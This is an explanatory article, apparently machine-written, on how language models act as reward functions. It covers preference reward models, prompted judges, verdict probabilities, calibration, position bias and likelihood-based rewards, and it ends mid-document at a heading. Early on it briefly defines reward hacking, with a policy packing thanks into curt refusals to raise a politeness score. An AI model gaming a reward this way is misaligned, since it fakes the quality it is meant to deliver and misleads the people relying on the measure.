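# How in-context learning and chain-of-thought let language models act as reward functions

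## Reward functions, and how a language model can supply one

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software tries something, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and training adjusts the software to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Someone has to supply the reward function. That is easy for a board game, where the rules determine who won, but no such rules determine whether a reply is polite or a summary is faithful.

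Researchers have therefore turned to large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a plain description of the desired behaviour, a model can score examples against it or write code that does the scoring. It relies on its ability to predict text, pick up a criterion from a prompt, and reason in words before giving a verdict. How much to trust the resulting reward depends on how well these abilities work for judging.

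### The reinforcement learning loop

A learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the loop with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. After each round, an algorithm updates the policy towards the actions that earned more reward. Over many rounds, the thermostat learns to heat the room only when it is cold.

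When the policy is itself a language model, the loop gets shorter. The prompt takes the place of the temperature reading, and the whole answer counts as a single action. The reward function returns one number for the finished answer, and the next prompt comes from a dataset, whatever the policy wrote last time. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

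Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and r is the reward function. The policy starts as a capable pretrained model, so developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts too far from that model.

The thermostat's reward fits on one line because a sensor already measures the temperature, but no sensor measures politeness. A programmer could award a point for every "please" and "thank you", but a policy could collect those points by packing thanks into a curt refusal. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. More rules would close some gaps, but the programmer would still have to decide how to weigh politeness against accuracy or brevity. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for an agent that should negotiate in a "versatile"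 way, a quality most people recognise but few could put into a formula. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that even in robotics and games, good reward functions usually take a great deal of manual trial and error.

Learning the reward from a handful of labels does not solve this problem. Suppose someone marks five replies as polite and five as rude, and the polite ones are also longer. A model fitted to those ten labels could learn to reward length instead of politeness. Many more labels would separate the two, but they cost money, and Kwon and colleagues point out that a user with different aims would need a new set.

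### The older solution: a scalar reward model

The established method is to collect many simple labels. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The two answers and the label form a preference pair. To build a scalar reward model, developers take a copy of a language model, replace the layer that predicts words with one that returns a single number, and train the model on these pairs. The number usually comes from the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. Lambert reports that 33,000 prompts were used to train the reward model alone for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed.

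A pair says which answer won but gives neither answer a score. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, set it out, the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ on prompt x is:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y_1)}}{e^{\,r(x,y_1)} + e^{\,r(x,y_2)}}$$

Suppose the model scores one reply at 2.0 and another at 0.5. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰·⁵ is about 1.65, the model predicts that an annotator would choose the first reply with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 82% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

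Training minimises the loss log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), averaged over all the pairs. In this example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the first reply and 1.70 if they chose the second, in which case the update moves the two scores towards the opposite order. Once trained, the scalar reward model replaces the annotators and scores every new answer the policy generates.

Language models can also supply the labels, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing body of work in which they choose the preferred item in each pair. Whether the labels come from people or language models, the criterion is spread across the reward model's weights, where nobody can read it, and changing it ordinarily requires collecting new pairs and retraining.

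### Prediction, in-context learning and chain-of-thought

A language model that can take its criterion from a prompt avoids that retraining. To see how, it helps to start with what the model computes. Pternea, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, describe a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words, which the chain rule of probability breaks into one conditional probability per word:

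$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A language model writes by computing probabilities for the next token. A program selects a token and adds it to the text, and the model computes again with the longer text as input. This process, called autoregressive prediction, produces all of the model's output, including any verdict it gives.

In-context learning means that a model adapts to a task using examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Chain-of-thought is reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. Cao and colleagues credit it with helping large models solve problems that take several steps. A judge is a language model that receives a criterion and an output and returns a verdict or score. The reasoning it writes before that verdict or score is called a rationale.

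The short prompt below applies all of this. It follows the format that Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* to have a language model label pairs of summaries.

```
A good summary is accurate and keeps the main point.
Decide which of the two summaries is better.

Text: The library closes on Friday for repairs and
reopens on Monday.
Summary 1: The library closes from Friday to Monday
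for repairs.
Summary 2: The library is shutting down.
Rationale: Summary 2 suggests a permanent closure,
which the text does not support.
Preferred summary: 1

Text: The rail company cancelled the 8:15 to Leeds.
Passengers took a bus and arrived forty minutes late.
Summary 1: The train to Leeds broke down, and
passengers arrived forty minutes late.
Summary 2: Passengers to Leeds took a bus after a
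cancellation and arrived forty minutes late.
Rationale:
```

The opening instruction and the worked library example supply the criterion, which the model applies to the Leeds text by in-context learning. Because the prompt ends at "Rationale:", the most likely continuation is a similar rationale, perhaps that the text never mentions a breakdown, and this rationale is the chain-of-thought. Lee and colleagues then append it to the prompt, add the words that introduce the verdict, and record the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token. They rescale those probabilities to add up to one, which gives the judgment distribution.

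The rationale affects the verdict because the model predicts the verdict from text that now includes the rationale. A sound observation about the breakdown should make "2" more probable, though a false one can make the wrong verdict more likely.

### Two routes to a reward

Cao and colleagues sort the uses of language models in reinforcement learning into four roles, one of which they call the reward designer. In that role, a language model either returns reward values itself or writes code that computes them.

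In the value-returning approach, the model reads an account of what the policy did and answers with a score or verdict, which a program converts into the reward. Kwon and colleagues introduced prompting a general-purpose model to do this. Developers can also train a model for the purpose. A generative reward model gives its verdict as text, often after written reasoning, whereas a scalar reward model returns only a number. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, distinguishes pointwise scoring, which rates each answer alone, from pairwise scoring, which picks the better of two. Because a pairwise verdict doesn't give the policy a number for a single answer, developers can have the judge label many preference pairs and then train a scalar reward model on them. Lee and colleagues tried this and also a more direct method, in which the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training and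 the rating serves as the reward.

In a variant for tasks with images, a vision-language model measures how closely a picture of the scene matches a sentence describing the goal. Cao and colleagues call all of these implicit reward models. The term can be confusing because Zhong and colleagues use "implicit reward" to mean a reward defined through the probabilities with which a model generates its answers.

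On the code-writing route, the language model receives a description of the task and the environment and returns a program. For the thermostat the program could be a single line:

```
reward = 1 if abs(temperature - 70) <= 2 else 0
```

Eureka, a system for simulated robots, also has the model revise its reward code based on training results. Cao and colleagues see the main advantage of such code as that a person can read, check and correct it. The code also runs without the language model, whereas a judge has to process every behaviour it scores. But code can only use quantities that the environment exposes. A simulator exposes the position and speed of a robot's hand, so reward code suits robotics. No variable holds the politeness of a reply, so a judge is the more natural choice for qualities like that.

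Neither route fully removes the old difficulty. Cao and colleagues warn that a model's biases can carry into the rewards it designs, and that the code relies on general knowledge from pretraining, which may be limited for specialised tasks.

### Measuring how reliable a judge is

The usual measure is judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches a reference label. Lee and colleagues take the more probable answer in each judgment distribution as the verdict and measure how often it matches the human choice, so a split of 0.6 to 0.4 counts the same as 0.99 to 0.01. A scalar reward model matches the label when it gives the better answer the higher score.

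The usefulness of the accuracy figure depends on where the labels come from. Human annotators often disagree, and Lambert and colleagues note that this limits accuracy on some older preference test sets to 60 to 70%, so a judge that scores 68% on such a set may have little room to improve. Ground-truth labels avoid this problem when a question has a known answer or a program has tests to pass. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue that hard questions need such labels because crowd workers who lack time or expertise may favour whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible.

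RewardBench was the first benchmark made for reward models. Each item has one prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The ordinary chat items mostly pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, while the hard chat items include answers that look good but respond to a slightly different request. The safety items cover dangerous requests, where the better answer is a refusal, and harmless requests that contain alarming words, where the better answer is a helpful reply. The reasoning items pair correct solutions with faulty ones in mathematics and six programming languages.

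*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of answers per prompt to four, only one of them correct. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users, which lowers the risk that they appeared in a model's training data. The Ties section instead uses prompts with several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer without scoring any of the seven much higher than the others. The Ties score combines this ranking with a check that the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

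If the better answer comes from a stronger model, a judge can score well by recognising that model's style. To prevent this, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, had GPT-4o write both answers in most pairs, with an error in one of them. In one example, the wrong answer only replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". Each answer has a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Hard accuracy is the judge's accuracy on comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and easy accuracy is its accuracy where the right answer does.

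JudgeBench also takes both answers in each pair from GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues sampled several responses to each difficult question and kept the questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. They show each pair to the judge twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour an answer for its place in the prompt (position bias). Opposite verdicts or two ties count as an error.

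| Benchmark | Authors | Contents | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues | 2,985 pairs: chat 358, hard chat 456, safety 740, reasoning 1,431; also about 17,200 pairs from older test sets, at half weight | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | 1,865 prompts: focus (staying on topic) 495, factuality 475, safety 450, mathematics 183, precise instructions 160, ties 102 | 25%, except in Ties |
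| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues | Mathematics 529, safety 441, code 228, chat 129 or 183 (the paper gives both) | 50% |
| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues | 350 pairs: knowledge 154, reasoning 98, mathematics 56, coding 42 | 25% or 50%, depending on the judge |

Random guessing can have two different scores on JudgeBench because a prompted judge sees each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. Tan and colleagues use a random baseline of 50%, which is right for a scalar reward model because it scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect the result. A prompted judge that tossed a coin each time would have to be right both times, and would score 25%. One that always chose the first answer would contradict itself on every pair and score zero. A prompted judge that scores 40% is therefore below the published baseline but well above the 25% expected from coin-tossing.

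## Turning next-token probabilities into a score

A judge assigns a probability to each of its possible verdicts, but a reward is a single number, so a program has to convert the probabilities into one. It can do this in several ways, and the choice affects which differences between answers the policy can learn from.

### From the verdict token to a number

Take a judge that must reply "Yes" if an answer is correct and "No" if it is not. At the position of the verdict, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some of that probability goes to variant spellings such as "yes", and some to tokens that are not verdicts at all. The program therefore adds up the probability of every token that counts as "Yes", does the same for "No", and rescales the two totals so that they sum to one. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, calculate the judge's probability of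 "Yes" in this way:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{T_{\text{Yes}}}{T_{\text{Yes}} + T_{\text{No}}}$$

The two T's are the totals for "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" gets 0.60, "yes" 0.06, "No" 0.20 and everything else 0.14, then P(Yes) is 0.66 / 0.86, or about 0.77. The rule for which tokens count needs some care, because accepting any token that begins like "No" matches 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including "November". In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, such stray tokens had so little probability that they hardly changed the results.

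The simplest reading of the reward is the top token, which gives 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The program can also use P(Yes) itself as the reward. If the judge scores on a scale, the program can compute the expected score, which is the sum of each score times its probability:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k} k \cdot P(k)$$

P(Yes) is the same formula with a scale of only 0 and 1.

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5. Answer A gets a 3 with probability 0.45 and a 4 with probability 0.55. Answer B gets a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.45. The top token is 4 for both, so they tie if that token is used as the score. The expected scores are 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 = 3.55 for A and 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 4.45 for B. Using only the top token discards the 0.45 probability that each answer gets a different score. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that very different distributions can share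 a top token.

Gulati and Wunder measured how much accuracy is lost by scoring with the bare verdict instead of P(Yes). They had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solve math problems and then judge their own solutions. They compared the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. On the GSM8K problem set, Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.873 with P(Yes) but only 0.582 with the bare verdict. The same switch lowered Gemma 3 12B from 0.848 to 0.703 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.697 to 0.545.

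Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) already used the expected score in *G-Eval*, weighting each score by its token probability, but they did not check whether this beat taking the top token. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* and found the expected score more accurate in most cases. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested small open judges and found that the expected score agreed better with human scores in most runs. They also tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. Each was best for at least one pairing of model and dataset, so no scale is a safe default.

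### Why a graded reward helps training

Many training algorithms learn from differences between answers to the same prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, give the formula for the advantage of answer i:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

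A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the group consists of answers A and B and the reward is the top token, both rewards equal the average of 4. The numerator of each advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. If the reward is the expected score instead, the average is 4.00 and the standard deviation is 0.45, which gives A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1.

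Dividing by the standard deviation also risks amplifying noise, because rewards of 4.00 and 4.01 would produce the same advantages of −1 and +1 as a much larger gap would. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore their graded score in any group where its standard deviation is below 0.1.

Another method uses the log-probability of a single token, chosen in advance because ordinary text never uses it. When the policy finishes a solution, the program looks up the log-probability of this token coming next, subtracts a constant (the token's typical log-probability in the starting model), and multiplies the result by a scaling factor. Training pushes this score towards 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. Computing it takes at most one extra token, whereas a separate judging step would require a second prompt and a second output. During training, the graded score supplements an automatic answer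 checker. Afterwards, it can rank solutions to questions that have no reference answer.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Many commercial models do not provide their token probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that no Claude model provided them as of March 2026, and that OpenAI's reasoning models did not provide them when reasoning was on. When an interface does return probabilities, a partial list is enough. Gulati and Wunder got almost identical results when they repeated their analysis with only the 20 most probable tokens, a typical limit for commercial interfaces.

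If the program can't get the probabilities, it can sample the judge's score several times and average the results. One sample each for answers A and B would still tie 30% of the time, because each has a 0.55 chance of a 4. With ten samples each, the averages would usually be close to 3.55 and 4.45, but this takes ten times as many calls. The sampling temperature must also be above 0. At 0, the judge always selects the most probable token, so repeated calls should return the same score.

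The simpler option is to ask the model to write a score on a finer scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 rate answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the comparisons between similar answers to the same prompt were ties. Using these ratings to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved.

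GPT-5 could tell many of the tied answers apart. On 7,000 pairs, 500 of them deliberately easy, asking it which answer was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the captured share of the possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the ratings had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison nearly always picked one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. A scale of 0 to 100 therefore does not guarantee a graded reward. However, Landesberg tested selection among finished answers and did not train a policy, so the harm from these ties in training is an inference from how algorithms like GRPO work.

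Liu, James and colleagues also estimated the loss by training a small model to combine the outputs of six judges and varying its inputs. The model's correlation with human scores was 0.26 with only top-token scores and 0.37 when expected scores were added. Adding further details of the distributions, such as their spread, raised the correlation only to 0.38, so most of the recoverable information was in the expected score.

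### How well calibrated the probabilities are

An expected score depends on the probabilities used to compute it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines a predictor as calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. If a calibrated judge assigns a P(Yes) of 0.8 to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be correct.

Overconfidence pulls the expected score towards the top token. If the judge in the earlier example put 0.99 on a score of 4 for both answers, the expected scores would be 3.99 and 4.01. Answer B would still score higher, but by 0.02 points instead of 0.90. A judge can therefore rank answers correctly even when it is poorly calibrated, with probabilities that are far too extreme.

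Early work gave some reason to trust the raw probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), among others, for the findings that pretrained models generally give well-calibrated next-token probabilities and that post-training makes their calibration significantly worse. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually starts with fine-tuning on example answers and continues with reinforcement learning or training on preferences.

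*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared Mistral 7B on question answering after each of three training stages. The pretrained version and the version then fine-tuned on examples were better calibrated than the version that also went through Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the model directly on preference pairs. That last version was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and fine-tuning on examples use a loss that is lowest when the probabilities are accurate, while preference optimization does not.

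*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar decline in OLMo 2, a model family with a fully public training pipeline. It tested how closely the model's outputs matched a target distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average mismatch rose from 0.236 in the pretrained model to 0.442 after post-training, increasing at every stage. Neither experiment involved judging, but developers usually build judges from post-trained models.

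Language models used as judges produce many probabilities close to 0 or 1. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, between 68% and 96% of the P(Yes) values were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4.1-mini returned its verdict in a structured data format, as automated pipelines often require, Qi and colleagues found more extreme values, with over 99% of the verdict probabilities above 0.999.

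Qi and colleagues then checked whether the judge was more confident when its verdict was right. The AUROC was 0.371 on judging summaries, which is worse than chance (0.5), and 0.523 and 0.511 on two fact-checking datasets. Three Qwen3.5 models scored between 0.32 and 0.49, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. But the results varied with the task. On seven criteria that the job site Indeed uses internally to check AI-written text, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC ranged from 0.602 to 0.995.

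Gulati and Wunder's figures are higher partly because their measure credits P(Yes) for both a correct verdict and the confidence behind it, while Qi and colleagues scored only the confidence. Qi and colleagues' results mean that the probability may add little to a bare verdict in some set-ups, not that P(Yes) ranks answers worse than chance.

Asking the judge to state a probability in words can give better-calibrated numbers than its token probabilities. Landesberg compared the two methods on 490 pairs. When token probabilities gave the first answer at least a 0.8 chance of being better, they averaged 0.98, but that answer won only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities in the same range averaged 0.88, and the answer won 76% of the time. Over the whole range, the average error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. But better calibration doesn't guarantee better ranking.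 Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for a confidence from 0 to 100, and this number separated right from wrong verdicts less well than the token probability on three of the four criteria where they compared the two.

There is much less evidence for the strongest closed models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers but left out calibration because most providers did not expose token probabilities.

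### Position bias and judging in both orders

When a judge compares two answers, its probabilities also reflect the order in which they appear. Norman and colleagues measured this position bias by showing each pair in both orders. Every answer then comes first once, so an unbiased judge should choose the first position half of the time. The bias is the distance from one half:

$$\text{position bias} = |\,P(\text{first answer wins}) - 0.5\,|$$

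On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human judgments, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, and their results could differ with it on. Repeating the same comparison does not expose this bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest among the judges tested for reliability, because it favoured the same position each time.

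A judge that wrongly favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on equally many would have a position bias of zero, because the errors cancel out. Norman and colleagues therefore also report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict. Across 16 judges, the median flip rate was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.127 to 0.380, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower flip rates on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

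A low bias on one task does not guarantee a low bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on news summaries, its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in only one. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. This is a concern for training, where the judge often compares several answers from the same policy.

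The usual remedy is to judge both orders and average the probabilities. Suppose q is the judge's preference for answer X without any bias, on the log-odds scale, and the first position adds a fixed amount b. With σ as the function that converts log-odds to probabilities, the averaged preference for X is:

$$\bar{P}(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,\sigma(q+b) + \sigma(q-b)\,]$$

The average is above one half whenever q is positive, so averaging picks the right winner, but it does not restore the margin. For example, if the unbiased preference is 0.62 (q = 0.5) and the bias is strong (b = 3), the judge gives X a probability of 0.97 in first place and 0.08 in second, for an average of 0.52. A program that uses only the verdicts would count one vote for each answer and record a tie. Wang and colleagues distinguish combining the two distributions before taking a verdict from combining the two verdicts afterwards.

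Averaging over the two orders doubles the number of judge calls, and the guarantee about the winner holds only if the position effect is equally strong in both. It also doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, because swapping the answers doesn't change their length.

Scoring each answer alone prevents the order of the answers from affecting the scores, but the order of the score options can still affect them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a remedy that rotates the list of options so that every score appears equally often in every position. This takes ten judgments per answer on a five-point scale.

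### Judging without left-to-right prediction

The judges above predict text from left to right, but a one-word verdict does not require left-to-right prediction. A masked language model learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap. In *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called ESFP-RM on two older models of this type, BERT and DeBERTa.

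ESFP-RM works in two stages. First, a left-to-right model called OPT writes two explanations of the answer, one on the assumption that it is correct and one on the assumption that it is not. The masked model then reads the prompt, the answer, a question about whether the answer is correct with a blank for the verdict, and one of the explanations. Because the explanation comes after the blank, a left-to-right model could not use it to fill the blank in. The reward is the higher of the two probabilities of "Yes":

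$$r(x,y) = \max_{e \,\in\, \{e_{\text{Yes}},\, e_{\text{No}}\}} P(\text{blank} = \text{Yes} \mid x, y, e)$$

Taking the maximum means that the reward reflects the most favourable explanation. A persuasive case for a wrong answer could therefore raise its reward.

Ning and colleagues compared this design with generative judges, with and without explanations. They tested each on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and then trained policies on the rewards. They used GPT-4o to compare each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on an ordinary scalar reward model. The table's last column gives average accuracy on three preference test sets that differ from the training data.

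| Judge | e-SNLI accuracy | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness | Win rate, summaries | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Qwen2.5 7B | 65.7% | 49.1% | 54.8% | 71.4% | 56.2% |
| Generative with explanation, Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 55.4% | 59.2% | 70.9% | 57.4% |
| Masked, DeBERTa | 59.8% | 41.3% | 46.3% | 64.2% | 54.5% |
| Masked with explanation (ESFP-RM), DeBERTa | 92.3% | 61.1% | 61.2% | 70.4% | 61.1% |

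The masked model's advantage depends on having an explanation, since without one it was the worst judge in every column. With explanations, ESFP-RM led in every column except summaries, where a generative judge based on Llama 3.1 8B did best with 73.1%. Some of its leads are small. On harmlessness, a generative Llama judge with explanations came within about a point. The win rates also leave out ties, which made up 46% of the helpfulness comparisons.

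Masked models may also be better calibrated. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge that grades answers against a known reference. Its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated before any correction, and temperature scaling made their calibration almost perfect. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, here 1.75, before converting them to probabilities. With two possible verdicts, this would turn a confidence of 0.98 into 0.90. It could not fix verdict probabilities that are nearly all the same, like those of GPT-4.1-mini in Qi and colleagues' tests.

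The results for ESFP-RM show that the verdict does not need left-to-right prediction. A left-to-right model still wrote the explanations, and better explanations helped only up to a point when Ning and colleagues tried versions of OPT from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The generative judges in the comparison had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether ESFP-RM's advantage would hold against a much larger judge.

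## Using the likelihood of an answer as its reward

A language model assigns a probability to every token of any text it processes, so it can score an answer without generating a verdict on it. A program can give the model a prompt and a finished answer, look up the probability of each token in the answer, and combine these probabilities into a likelihood reward. The reward is higher when the answer is more probable under the model.

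In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that using likelihood as a reward is more than a rule of thumb. They claim that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. If they are right, developers could extract the reward from an existing model without preference pairs or a separate reward model.

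### Deriving a reward from next-token prediction

The derivation treats writing as a series of decisions in which each action is a single token rather than the whole answer. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Choosing a token leads to exactly one new state, the old text with that token added (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025). This continues until the model chooses an end marker or reaches the length limit. These definitions cover every part of the decision process except the reward.

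Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour, rather than for a policy that earns a given reward. Here the recorded behaviour is the training text, and the experts are the people who wrote it.

The next step uses a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from choosing token a in state s and then continuing as well as possible. In the "soft" version, the policy also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so it does not always pick the token with the highest Q. The best policy chooses each token with this probability:

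$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

A language model uses the same formula to turn its logits, the raw scores it gives to tokens, into probabilities. Li and colleagues use a form of inverse reinforcement learning that searches for the Q-function under which the expert's choices are most probable. Next-token training solves the same problem, with logits in place of the Q-function and the training text in place of the expert's choices. The trained model's logits are therefore a soft Q-function for a reward that explains the text.

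Q includes everything that follows a token, so getting the reward for the token alone means subtracting the value V of the next state. This subtraction is called the inverse soft Bellman operator. Leaving out a temperature setting that Li and colleagues include, it is:

$$r(s_h,a_h) = Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1}), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π gives Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s). Substituting this for Q gives:

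$$r(s_h,a_h) = \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

To score a whole answer y, the program adds up the rewards of its tokens. Each state's value is subtracted at one token and added back at the next, so the values in the middle cancel. The value after the last token is zero by definition. What remains is the log-probability of the answer plus the value of the prompt x:

$$\sum_{h} r(s_h,a_h) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

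A toy model that chooses between two tokens at each step scores the answer "Thank you". "Thank" has a logit of 2 and its alternative has 1. After "Thank", "you" has a logit of 3 and its alternative has 0. The value of the prompt is log(e² + e¹) = 2.31, and the value after "Thank" is log(e³ + e⁰) = 3.05. The token rewards are 2 − 3.05 = −1.05 and 3 − 0 = 3, for a total of 1.95. The log-probability of the answer is −0.36, and adding the prompt's value of 2.31 also gives 1.95.

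V(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so ranking answers by their endogenous reward gives the same order as ranking them by probability. The rewards of single tokens are less meaningful, because next-token training doesn't determine how the total is divided among them. For example, adding 5 to every logit at one position would shift reward from one token to its neighbour without changing any of the probabilities.

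### The assumption about the training text

So far the argument is algebra, and it would hold for a model trained on any text. To conclude that the reward measures quality, Li and colleagues must assume that the training text comes from a near-optimal expert, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* also points out. In their theorems, the expert writes each answer with a probability proportional to e raised to its true reward. An answer worth one more point of reward would then be about 2.7 times as common, so an answer's frequency would directly measure its quality.

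Text from the internet does not fit this description well. A popular misconception can appear more often than its correction, and a model that has learned these frequencies will give the misconception the higher reward. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this problem "mimetic bias" in *LC-ERD*. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a model could strengthen its own false or harmful habits by rewarding them.

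Likelihood can also mislead when the model is mostly right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, split evenly among ten wordings. Another 30% of the time, it gives one wrong answer, always in the same words. Each correct wording has a probability of 0.06 and a log-probability of −2.8. The wrong answer has a log-probability of −1.2, so it gets a higher reward than any correct one. A judge that reads the answer and gives a verdict does not have this problem, because its score does not depend on how many other ways the answer could be phrased.

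Given the assumption about the expert, Li and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first limits the preference error, which is the gap between the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ under the true reward and the same probability under the endogenous reward:

$$|\,P_{\text{true}}(y_1 \succ y_2) - P_{\text{endogenous}}(y_1 \succ y_2)\,| \le \tfrac{1}{2} H \varepsilon$$

H is the length of the answers in tokens, and ε is the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probability for any token in any context. Even when ε is small, this limit is loose for long answers. With ε = 0.01, the model's probability for every token is within about 1% of the expert's, yet the limit reaches 1 for answers of 200 tokens. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative for answers of that length or longer.

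The second guarantee limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the expert. A model that imitates an expert can make an early mistake and then have to continue from text that the expert would never have written, so its errors compound. The upper limit on its shortfall grows with H², where H is the length of the answer. For a policy trained on the endogenous reward, the limit grows only with H, so doubling the answer length doubles this limit but quadruples the one for imitation. Because these are upper limits, a smaller one does not prove that the trained policy is better.

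Li and colleagues also show that repeating the procedure does not improve the policy further. The trained policy is already optimal for its reward. It would also be optimal for a new reward extracted from it, so a second round of training would return the same policy.

This argument assumes that training finds the exact optimum. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) shows how far a single round with limited samples can fall short. If the top token never has a probability above 0.9, the most probable answer of 100 tokens has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A round with about 38,000 samples or fewer may fail to raise that answer's probability even to one half. More rounds could then still change the policy, but they would push it towards answers that are already probable under the model, whether or not they are good.

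### Accuracy on preference benchmarks

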